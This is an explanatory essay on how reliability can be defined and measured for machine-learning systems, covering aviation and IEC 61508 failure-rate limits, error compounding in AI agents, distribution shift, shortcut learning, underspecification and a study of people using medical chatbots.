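# Reliability of self-learning systems: how far research is from AI that can be depended on in everyday and high-stakes use

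## What a claim of reliability means

A self-learning system is a computer system that learns its behaviour from data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include spam filters, translation software, chatbots, programs that look for tumours on scans and the vision systems of self-driving cars. Reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job, for a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. Engineers have long made claims of this kind about aircraft and nuclear reactors. People use the word more loosely for self-learning systems, often to mean little more than a good test score.

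### How developers make a self-learning system

In supervised learning, the most familiar method, people collect examples and attach the right answer, called a label, to each one. For example, they might label a street photograph "pedestrian". They usually use these examples to train a neural network, a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm runs the examples through the network, computes how wrong the outputs are (the loss), adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. Developers first train language models, the systems behind chatbots, with a variant that needs no human labels. The model predicts the next word of a text, and the actual next word serves as the right answer. Developers then train the model further for particular tasks, with labelled examples or with reinforcement learning, which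 replaces the label with a numerical reward for good results.

The loss rarely reaches zero. Even when it does, nothing guarantees correct outputs on new inputs, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US committee report on learned components in systems such as cars and aircraft. Some theorems bound the loss on new data, but they rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training as a test set and measure the finished network's accuracy, the share of these examples it gets right. This accuracy indicates performance in use only to the extent that the test set resembles the inputs the network receives in use.

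A conventional software component can be checked against a written specification. The National Academies point out that the specification for a learned component is its set of training examples, which always has gaps because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

Many systems are frozen after training, so every user gets the same parameters. If the developer later retrains the system on new cases, the result is a new version that needs its own tests. Other systems keep learning during use. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, observe that current safety standards expect engineers to specify and verify the correct behaviour completely before operation, and it is unclear how such standards could apply to a system that keeps adapting. A language model with frozen parameters falls between the two if it keeps notes from earlier tasks, because its behaviour can then drift without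 retraining.

### The three parts of a claim

A reliability claim means something only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating domain and evidence. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) draws these as the corners of a triangle. Without a definition of failure, nobody can count failures. The operating domain is the set of conditions under which the claim should hold. It covers the intended users, the kinds of input, the software tools the system depends on, and any drift or attack that the supplier expects the system to withstand. The National Academies give the example of a car that drives itself only on motorways, in daytime and in good weather. If nobody writes the operating domain down, the supplier can always explain away a failure as misuse.

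Evidence of reliability combines tests before release with monitoring afterwards, and it goes out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that when the model, the prompt, a tool or a policy changes, whatever parts the change affects must be retested. The evidence also has to cover the whole system, because an action can be wrong even when each component seems to have worked. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

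The table below writes out two claims. The everyday one is for an airline's chatbot, like the one that gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian tribunal decided in 2024. The chatbot column is an illustration and does not describe any real airline's practice. The other column follows a claim that Pan and colleagues filled in for tests of self-driving cars, which are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can kill, injure or do other grave harm.

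| | Airline chatbot (illustration) | Self-driving test cars (Pan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Tell customers what the fare rules entitle them to | Drive on public roads under the state's rules for testers |
| Failure | An answer about a price, refund or deadline that conflicts with the rules in force, whether or not the customer notices | A disengagement: the car leaves autonomous mode (not a crash) |
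| Operating domain | Customers writing in English or French about the airline's own tickets; one version of the model and of the rules | Public roads in California, December 2017 to November 2019, four companies |
| Exposure (how much use) | Conversations | Miles |
| Evidence | Staff check a random sample of real conversations every month | Event and mileage records that the state requires |
| Main weakness | Someone has to judge each sampled answer | Misses dangerous driving in which nobody took over |

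To complete its claim about the chatbot, the airline would add a maximum failure rate and a time period, such as fewer than one failure per 1,000 conversations over the next three months. How low the rate should be depends on how much harm a failure would cause.

The exposure row is easy to skip, but leaving it out can reverse a comparison, as it would in the Californian data. Waymo's cars logged 224 disengagements and Zoox's only 58, but Waymo had driven far more miles. Per 1,000 miles, Waymo had 0.083 disengagements and Zoox had 0.593, about seven times as many. Pan and colleagues also tested whether the rates were falling. Waymo's seemed to drop by about 2 per cent a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as the simplest statistical model allows. Once the analysts widened the error bars to match, they could not distinguish the drop from zero. After the same correction,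 they could still distinguish the declines at Cruise (7 per cent a month) and Pony AI (about 14 per cent) from zero. These figures are old, and they are a poor measure of how dangerous the cars were, since a disengagement depends partly on a human choosing to take over. But the public can check what the companies counted, where and over how many miles, which is more than most advertised accuracy figures offer.

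### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. The resulting error may spread from one component to the next, or disappear when the system overwrites it. It causes a failure only if it reaches the point where users receive the service.

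A case from the National Academies shows how this works for a learned component. Researchers found that an image classifier for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. That reliance is the fault. It does no damage as long as the bears stand in snow and the dogs stand on lawns. A photograph of a dog in winter would activate it, and the label "bear" would be a failure of the classifier. Now suppose the classifier sits inside a wildlife alarm that also requires a signal from a heat sensor. For the alarm as a whole, the wrong label is only an internal error, and no failure occurs unless a false warning goes out or a real one does not. (Machine-learning papers use "error rate" for the share of wrong outputs, which in this vocabulary are failures of the component.)

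An engineer who finds a failure in ordinary code can often trace it to a particular line. This is much harder in a large neural network, where the fault lies somewhere in millions of parameters. The National Academies consider it impossible to find gaps and errors by inspecting those parameters. This difficulty is one reason reliability claims for learned systems are based on counting failures.

Avižienis and colleagues judge a system against its function, which may differ from its written specification. A service can therefore meet its specification and still fail, because the specification left something out. They accept that this makes failures potentially "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise a failure only from its consequences. Learned systems are especially likely to meet a specification and still fail. A classifier that labels every training picture correctly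 has met its only specification, but it can still label a new picture of a dog as a bear.

### Reliability and its neighbours

Accuracy is the proportion of questions in a particular set that a system answers correctly. It does not account for how much the system will be used, and it counts a misspelt name the same as a deleted database. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and its failures are independent, the probability that it gets through 100 uses without a failure is about 37 per cent (0.99^100). Whether 99 per cent accuracy amounts to high reliability therefore depends on how many uses the claim covers.

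The National Academies define safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and treat a system as safe when that risk is below the level society tolerates for that use. A chatbot that misstates a shop's opening hours every day is unreliable but, for most purposes, safe. A reliable system can also be unsafe, as when a car works exactly as designed but meets a situation its designers never equipped it for. Avižienis and colleagues define security as the absence of unauthorised access to, or handling of, a system's state. A chatbot could answer every fare question correctly and still let an intruder read customers' records.

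The National Academies define the remaining terms by how far conditions differ from those expected. Reliability is the ability to perform well under controlled and expected conditions. Robustness is the ability to keep performing well when conditions are somewhat off, for example when the data differ slightly from the training data. Resilience is the ability to perform, or recover, under conditions nobody predicted. In their view, machine-learning researchers have mostly studied the reliability of models in isolation and have recently turned to robustness, while resilience remains "largely unaddressed".

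The boundary between reliability and robustness depends on the operating domain. If a driving system's domain is clear daylight, its behaviour in thin fog counts as robustness, but if the supplier adds fog to the domain, the same behaviour counts as reliability. A supplier can therefore improve a reliability figure by narrowing the domain, without changing the system, so it helps to check the domain before reading the figure.

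Other authors define these terms differently, so two papers that both report "reliability" may have measured quite different things. Avižienis and colleagues treat reliability ("continuity of correct service") and safety as separate attributes of a broader quality, dependability, and define robustness as dependability in the face of external faults. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat robustness and safety as parts of reliability, along with consistency and predictability. By "safety" they mean only that the damage from failures stays bounded, and they leave it out of their overall score because an average would hide rare catastrophes. Rueß and Burton call a network "resilient" if changing an input by less than a set distance never alters the output, a property the National Academies would presumably call robustness.

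### Three hard cases

A system can be reliably wrong. Rabanser and colleagues use twelve metrics to study AI agents, which are language models that take actions through software tools over several steps. To measure one of these, outcome consistency, they run each task several times, note the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over the tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. It also scores 1 if it always fails, which is higher than the 0.64 it would get for succeeding nine times in ten.

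The metric does this because it is designed to measure reliability independently of capability. This separation is useful because users can avoid giving an agent tasks it always fails, but they can't avoid random failures this way. However, the formula measures only repeatability. An agent that always fails has zero reliability in the sense defined at the start, so its consistency score means little without its success rate.

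A medical chatbot that answers every question with "ask your doctor" will never recommend a wrong dose, but Avižienis and colleagues would still class its refusals as failures, because it delivers no service. They call a system fail-safe if all its failures are minor, and they note that safety and availability (readiness for correct service) can conflict. Pan and colleagues count an abstention or a hand-over to a human as reliable behaviour, but only if the system has detected that its reasoning was incomplete or unsupported, which a chatbot that refuses everything has not done. A reliability claim should therefore state which refusals count as failures, and report the share of questions answered alongside the share answered wrongly.

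Refusing to act is not always safe either. Rueß and Burton use the example of an automatic emergency brake, which overrides the driver when a collision is imminent. A brake that never acts prevents no accidents, though braking wrongly can cause severe harm. The brake also can't hand the decision back to the driver, who wouldn't have time to react.

The sources disagree most sharply about correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Pan and colleagues hold that a correct answer after an invalid chain of steps is still a failure of reasoning. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, the invalid reasoning looks more like an error that never reached the user. The bear classifier supports the stricter view. Each time it recognised a bear by the snow, its correct answer made it look more dependable than it was, because the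 same reasoning could fail on the next case.

If invalid reasoning counts as a failure, someone has to judge the steps as well as the answer. Pan and colleagues also warn that a fluent chain of reasoning can be a rationalisation after the fact, so the written steps may not be what produced the answer. A workable rule is to count invalid reasoning as a failure when the reasoning is part of what the user receives, as when a doctor reads the grounds for a suggested diagnosis, or when it is used to authorise an action. In other cases, it is better to log it as an error and treat it as evidence about future failures.

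## How low the failure rate must be

How low a failure rate must be depends on the risk, and the simplest way to calculate risk is to multiply the probability of a harm by its severity. But most systems can do several kinds of harm, which one probability and one severity can't describe. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, gives the example of riding his bicycle. He is certain to keep scratching himself on something every couple of months, and a car may one day kill him. Combining the certainty of some harm with the severity of a scratch makes cycling look about as risky as using a screwdriver, while combining it with the severity of death makes cycling look like jumping off a tall building. The usual solution is to multiply the probability of each harm by its own severity and add up the results.

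### Why an average is not enough

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so the more dangerous of two programs can have the higher score. Suppose two programs read the same million scans, of which 100 show a deadly condition. Program A misses 50 of the 100 and makes 950 minor mistakes on the other scans, so its accuracy is 99.9 per cent. Program B finds all 100 but makes 2,000 minor mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.8 per cent. If a missed case is 1,000 times as bad as a minor mistake, program A does about 25 times as much harm as program B (50,950 units against 2,000).

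Training tends to produce programs like A. The National Academies note that statistical learning usually reaches a low overall error rate by making more errors on rare cases so that it makes fewer on common ones. Unless the rare cases are harmless, the average error rate will make the system look more reliable than it is.

Adding up weighted harms corrects for this, but someone has to choose the weights, and if a death has any finite weight, enough small improvements can outweigh an additional one. Aviation regulators avoid that trade-off by setting a separate limit for each grade of severity.

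### One in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance for makers of large passenger aircraft. It grades "failure conditions", such as the loss of all braking, by severity and gives a maximum average probability per flight hour for each grade.

| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
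| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure, often written 10⁻⁹, comes from fairly rough estimates. In the 1960s, the British authority that certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, and concluded that a new aircraft's systems should cause fewer than one per 10 million hours. Because checking every hazard against that total at once proved impractical, the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion hours.

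The limit applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours in total. A condition at the limit would have about a 9 per cent chance of occurring during the fleet's life. If 100 conditions were all at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be nine. The FAA says that its figures are not accident-rate goals. Actual accident rates are counted in other units, such as deaths per flight. The National Academies cite a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. At that rate, a person who took one flight every day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

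Meeting the numerical target isn't enough for the FAA, which also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, with very narrow exceptions. Nor will it accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the condition can occur. On a natural reading of the single-failure rule, an aircraft would break it if one wrong output from a neural network could cause a crash, however accurate the network was.

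The derivation also depends on listing the ways a system can fail. Engineers can do this for a braking system and divide the risk among the failures. It's hard to see how anyone could do it for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, since nobody knows how many kinds of catastrophic answer there are. A limit this low is also very hard to confirm by testing alone, because that would take billions of flight hours.

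### The four levels of IEC 61508

Many other industries use IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic equipment that performs a safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high (*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, Part 1, 2010). The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with two bands of permitted failure rates. The band for equipment that has to act no more than once a year limits dangerous failures per demand, meaning each time the equipment has to act. The band for equipment that acts more often or all the time limits dangerous failures per hour.

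| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (rarely used equipment) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The figures per demand in these bands come from a summary by Pepperl+Fuchs and the figures per hour from one by PR electronics, both makers of industrial instruments. The lowest failure rates in SIL 4, 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, match the limits that the IEC gives. Nobody may claim a lower rate for a single safety system, because the IEC considers these the best that relatively complex equipment can currently achieve.

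Secondary accounts sometimes confuse the two columns. Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ Frequently Asked Questions* prints the per-demand bands under the heading "per hour", which makes SIL 4 look 10,000 times laxer than it is for equipment in continuous use. Converting between the columns requires knowing how often the equipment has to act. According to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, the demand rate and the tolerable rate of hazardous events together determine the permitted failure rate per demand. A safety valve that has to close once in ten years, and sticks once in 1,000 demands, fails to prevent an accident about once in 10,000 years. If a car's vision system classified ten images a second and got one in 100,000 dangerously wrong, which is the strictest per-demand figure in the table, it would have a dangerous failure about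 every three hours.

The IEC doesn't specify which functions need which level. The National Academies suggest SIL 1 for traffic lights at a junction and SIL 4 for an aircraft's electronic flight controls. They also note that a 5 per cent error rate on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, counts as excellent, whereas critical subsystems must have failure rates below 10⁻⁹. They call this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

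They are probably right that the gap is huge, but these two figures can't measure it, because the first is per image and the standard's 10⁻⁹ is per hour. A vision system with a 5 per cent error rate at ten images a second would produce 1,800 wrong labels an hour. Many of these would do no harm, for example because the system labelled the next image correctly or because the mislabelled object was a distant tree. The size of the gap depends on how often a wrong label leads to a dangerous action, and a test on still photographs doesn't measure that.

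Hardware fails at random as it wears out, and engineers can estimate how often. Systematic failures come from design mistakes and recur whenever the same conditions do. The IEC accepts that engineers generally can't put a probability on systematic failures, and it lets a supplier claim the target rate after meeting all of the standard's requirements. A frozen neural network doesn't wear out, so almost all its wrong outputs are systematic. According to the National Academies, the established methods for preventing such failures generally don't suit learned components, because these have no full specification. A developer who claims SIL 4 for a neural network therefore has no count of random failures or accepted procedure to support the claimed failure rate.

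### Long tasks and large numbers of users

The calculation that gave 37 per cent for 100 uses also applies to the steps of a single task. If steps fail independently and nobody corrects errors, an AI agent with a success rate of *p* per step completes all *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
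| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent needs a failure rate per step about ten times lower to have the same chance of success on a task ten times as long. A success rate that seems excellent in short exchanges can therefore be too low for a long job.

Both assumptions matter a lot. If one task in 100 involves a file the agent can't read, every step of that task might fail while all other steps succeed. Steps would still succeed 99 per cent of the time, but so would 99 per cent of the 100-step tasks, instead of 37 per cent. If every task instead contained exactly one failed step, the success rate per step would again be 99 per cent, but no task would succeed. In learned systems, failures seem more likely to cluster than to spread evenly, since a model that misreads a file once will often misread it again. The task success rate is then higher than the formula predicts, but retrying failed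 tasks helps less.

When a system has a backup, both parts must fail to cause a disaster, so clustered failures make disaster more likely. If two flight computers fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If 1 per cent of one computer's failures also disable the other, both fail about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. The FAA warns that failures may not be independent in practice and asks for specific studies of this.

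Repairing errors can make an agent much more reliable on long tasks. If an agent catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors before they do any damage, its success rate per step rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. However, something has to notice the error first, the fix can introduce a new one, and some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone.

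The number of failures also grows with the number of users. If 1.2 billion people each use a system once a week, and it makes a serious error once in a million uses, there will be 1,200 serious errors a week, or one every eight or nine minutes. A single user would wait about 19,000 years on average to see one, so users can learn almost nothing from personal experience about whether the rate is acceptable. To limit serious errors to one a year across all users, the developer would need a rate of about one in 62 billion uses.

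The figure of 1,200 is an average, and it holds whether or not the errors are independent. But errors can cluster if everyone uses the same model, because one fault can affect many people at once. The system might go for months without a serious error, then make tens of thousands in a day when a news event prompts many people to ask the same question.

### Three standards of "reliable enough"

Whether 1,200 serious errors a week is too many depends partly on what people would have done without the system. There are at least three standards for deciding, and a system can meet one but not another: a fixed maximum rate, a comparison with the average human, and a duty to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

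The figures in this example are invented and don't reflect the record of real robotaxis. In some country, human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, 800 in cars and 200 on foot. If self-driving cars replaced all the human drivers, 500 people would die each year, 200 in cars and 300 on foot. Total deaths would halve, but 100 more pedestrians would die.

Under a fixed rate, the answer depends on the limit the regulator chooses and which deaths it covers. The car passes a limit of 600 deaths a year but fails a limit of 400, and it also fails a separate limit of 200 pedestrian deaths. The best argument for a fixed rate is that manufacturers know the target before they start designing and can't lower it by picking a convenient comparison. Separate limits can also protect a group that gets little benefit from the product. Aviation has kept the Concorde figures for decades because the FAA judges that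 the safety achieved in service remains acceptable. The best argument against a fixed rate is that it doesn't account for the alternative. A limit of 400 would ban the car and leave the roads to human drivers, who kill twice as many people as the car does.

The car is easily safer than the average human driver if only total deaths count. The argument for this standard is strong, because 500 more people die each year the car is refused. But the people it saves are mostly in cars, while pedestrians as a group are worse off, and many of them never chose to take part. The average is also a low standard in some respects because it includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful, sober driver might be less safe after switching.

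A more basic problem is that current behaviour may not show what risk society finds acceptable. IEC 61508 defines tolerable risk as risk that is acceptable by the current values of society. Ladkin applies this definition to German roads, where more than 5,000 people a year were dying when he wrote. People kept driving, so in some sense they accepted the risk, and the roads were safe by the standard's definition. The same reasoning would make every other country's roads safe, whatever their death rates. Yet police and governments were campaigning to reduce the deaths, which suggests that society did not find the number acceptable. A regulator can make the comparison stricter by requiring the car to be no worse than human drivers for each group of road users, a test this car would fail.

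The third standard, ALARP, goes back to a 1949 English judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. It requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until the cost of the next measure would be grossly out of proportion to the risk removed. Death figures alone can't show whether a car meets this standard, because the answer also depends on what else the manufacturer could do. Suppose a $200 thermal camera in each of 10 million cars would prevent 150 pedestrian deaths a year for 15 years. The cost would be about $900,000 per life saved, which few people would call grossly disproportionate, so the manufacturer would have to fit the camera even if the car were already safer than human drivers. If the only way to prevent more deaths were to drive everywhere at walking pace, the manufacturer could reasonably refuse.

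ALARP's great advantage is that the duty to improve a product continues after it passes some threshold. It also directs attention to the particular people still at risk. But the manufacturer usually knows most about the costs and has a reason to overstate them. ALARP can also allow deaths to shift from passengers to pedestrians when preventing the extra deaths would be very expensive.

Combining all three looks more defensible for this car than using any one alone. The car would have to cause fewer deaths in total than human drivers, keep pedestrian deaths under a ceiling that no argument about cost can override, and meet ALARP below that ceiling. The regulator would have to choose the ceiling. If it were 200, the car could not be introduced until its makers had prevented at least 100 pedestrian deaths a year, and each year of delay would mean 500 more deaths overall.

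## Why test results do not carry over to use

A regulator who has set a maximum failure rate still has to find out whether a system stays below it. Before release, most of the evidence is test scores. A score carries over to use only if the cases in the test and in use come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as common in use as in the test.

When this assumption holds and a system gets 95 per cent of 10,000 randomly chosen cases right, its accuracy on later cases from the same distribution is almost certainly between 94 and 96 per cent, regardless of the network's size or how it reaches its answers. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2009) that most machine learning research assumes a fixed distribution of this kind. But according to the National Academies, the distribution inevitably changes in real applications.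 Researchers call a difference between the training or test data and the data in use a distribution shift.

### A different mix of cases

Suppose a system diagnoses common conditions correctly 95 per cent of the time and rare ones 60 per cent of the time. In a test where 5 per cent of patients have rare conditions, it scores 93 per cent. In a specialist clinic where 40 per cent do, it scores 81 per cent. The system has not changed, but its error rate has nearly tripled, from about 7 to 19 per cent.

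A clinic that knows its own mix of patients can redo this calculation before it buys the system. But the test measures accuracy least precisely on rare cases, where accuracy matters most to the clinic. A test with 1,000 patients would include only 50 with rare conditions, and a score of 60 per cent on 50 patients is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 46 to 74 per cent. The clinic could therefore expect an overall accuracy of between 76 and 86 per cent, and only if its rare cases are no harder than those in the test.

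In covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency but each input keeps the same probability of each answer. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) defines label shift as a change in how often each answer occurs, while the cases with a given answer look the same as before. Label shift can do damage even when accuracy stays constant. For example, a program might correctly classify 90 per cent of ill people and 90 per cent of healthy people. If half the people in the test are ill, 90 per cent of its alarms are correct. If it then screens 10,000 people of whom 100 are ill, it raises 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones. Its accuracy is still 90 per cent, but only one alarm in twelve is correct.

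### New answers and new kinds of case

The correct answer to the same input can also change. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter that learns from one group of users and then sorts a new user's email. This works if users mostly agree on what spam is, but one user may want a newsletter that another considers spam. An airline's chatbot that has learned the refund rules correctly may also start giving wrong answers on the day the airline changes them, even though customers ask the same questions as before.

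A supplier can often spot a change in the mix of inputs by looking at the inputs alone, but a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers is harder to spot because someone has to find out the correct answers. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, point out that the covariate shift assumption, which requires this relation to stay the same, can't be verified statistically in their setting, where nobody has labelled any cases from the place of use. A supplier in that position might see inputs that look normal while the failure rate climbs.

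Some situations that arise in use are unlike anything in the test. The National Academies describe a drone that learned to race by reinforcement learning and beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily beat the drone. Reweighting the old results could not have predicted this, because they included no flights on the new track.

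Even a small share of new cases can cause most of a system's failures. If a system fails once in 10,000 familiar cases, and 1 per cent of the cases in use are of a new kind, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, depending on how it handles the new ones. A test on familiar cases does not show where in that range the rate lies. The system could hand new cases to a person, but only if it can recognise them as new.

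### A bound on error under shift

If the distribution is going to change, it would be useful to know how much worse the system could get. Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known result of this kind, for classifiers that choose between two answers. In slightly simplified notation:

*e*(use) ≤ *e*(test) + ½*D* + 4√[(2*d* ln 2*m* + ln 2/δ) / *m*] + λ

Here *e*(use) is the classifier's error rate in use. The table explains the terms on the right-hand side and gives each an invented but fairly generous value.

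| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *e*(test) | The classifier's error rate on the distribution the test came from | 0.05 |
| ½*D* | How different the two sets of inputs look to this type of classifier. For any two classifiers of the type, compare how often they disagree on test inputs and on inputs from use. The largest gap for any pair is ½*D*. | 0.30 |
| 4√[…] | A correction for estimating *D* from samples of *m* unlabelled inputs from each setting. The VC dimension *d* is the largest number of inputs that this type of classifier can label in every possible way, and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. | 0.68 |
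| λ | The error rates, in the test and in use, of the single classifier that does best in both settings combined, added together | 0.04 |

The proof compares our classifier with the best joint classifier, *h*\*. Whenever our classifier is wrong in use, either *h*\* is also wrong or the two disagree, so *e*(use) is at most the error rate of *h*\* in use plus the rate of disagreement in use. By the definition of *D*, the rate of disagreement is at most ½*D* higher in use than in the test. In the test, the two can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates. Together, these bounds show that *e*(use) is at most *e*(test) + ½*D* + λ, and the square-root term allows for the limited samples.

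The example values add up to 1.07. Since an error rate can never exceed 1, this bound guarantees nothing, and theorists call it vacuous. Most of the total comes from the square-root term, even though the example assumes a million unlabelled inputs from each setting and a VC dimension of only 1,000. A neural network's VC dimension grows at least roughly in proportion to its number of parameters times its number of layers, so a modern network would need an impractically large amount of data to get a useful bound.

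Other terms in the bound also cause problems. *D* is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers, which is infeasible to compute for neural networks, and Breitholtz and Johansson note that approximating it gives an underestimate, whereas a guarantee requires an overestimate. λ depends on the error rate in use, so estimating it requires labelled cases from use, and a developer who had enough of those could measure the system's error rate directly. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) adds that λ makes the bound very loose in many cases. But λ can't be dropped, because if it is large, no classifier of this type does well in both settings, and no amount of training on the old data will help.

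Researchers have since proposed many alternatives. Breitholtz and Johansson list 25 published bounds and mark none as fully computed in the original paper. They computed four bounds themselves on two tasks, one with images of digits and one with X-rays, under conditions that favoured the theory. All four were vacuous at first. Some became tight after they trained a rough version of the network on part of the training data and bounded only the effect of the remaining training. This is progress, but the tasks satisfied two assumptions that a hospital couldn't check: covariate shift and overlap (every kind of case in use also occurs in the old data).

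According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), bounds of this general form seem inevitably to contain a term that can't be estimated. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) claims to give a bound that can be estimated from samples, even when the inputs don't overlap. But estimating a change in the right answers requires knowing some of the new ones. For now, the most dependable way to find a system's error rate in a new hospital is to have doctors there label a few hundred of its cases.

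### Shortcuts

Distribution shift does the most damage when a system has learned the wrong thing, like the bear classifier that relied on snow. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. The researchers trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned positions instead of shapes.

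The ordinary test could not have revealed this, because a network could get the same passing score by recognising shapes, checking positions or counting white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the training data showed which rule the researchers wanted, either.

A classifier that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. Geirhos and colleagues explain that it had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. To see how well this can work, suppose 40 of 100 patients at one hospital have pneumonia and 2 of 100 at another. A program that ignores the lungs and flags everyone at the first hospital would find 40 of the 42 cases and wrongly flag 60 of the 158 other patients.

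Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets contain many shortcuts, since cows usually do stand on grass. If developers anticipate a shortcut, they can add training examples that break the pattern, such as cows on beaches. The National Academies also recommend tools that show which part of an image led to an answer, but note that using them takes a lot of labour. Neither approach guarantees that developers will find every shortcut.

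### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows that systems with the same design, training data and test score often have different faults. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the ordinary test. Which of them the developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, a number that determines, among other things, the network's initial parameters.

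The researchers took training pipelines of the kind used in real products for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained several models with each pipeline, changing only details that left the ordinary test score the same. They then gave the models stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. In all four areas, models with equal ordinary scores got different results on the stress tests. Greater difficulty alone doesn't explain these differences, because it should have lowered all the models' scores by about the same amount.

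Underspecification calls for a different remedy from an ordinary shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues describe one such shortcut, in which a program for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks carried real information, so any model that did as well as possible on those images would have used them, and the developer had to change the data. When a process is underspecified, a model without the fault may do just as well on the ordinary test, and the developer needs another way to identify that model.

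A stress test can compare accuracy across groups of patients, use data that differ in a known way (such as scans from another machine), or change one detail of an input and check whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. All of these require someone to think of the right group, machine or detail. Because of underspecification, a supplier who retrains a network on the same data and gets the same test score also can't assume that the new version will behave like the old one in use.

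### When people use the system

Tests usually leave out the user. A medical exam question gives a chatbot all the relevant facts, whereas a worried person has to decide what to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised Oxford study that measured how much difference this makes, with 1,298 people in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, and agreed on the right response to each, from looking after oneself to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted. Each group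 provided 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% on average | 56.3% on average |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing a response and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

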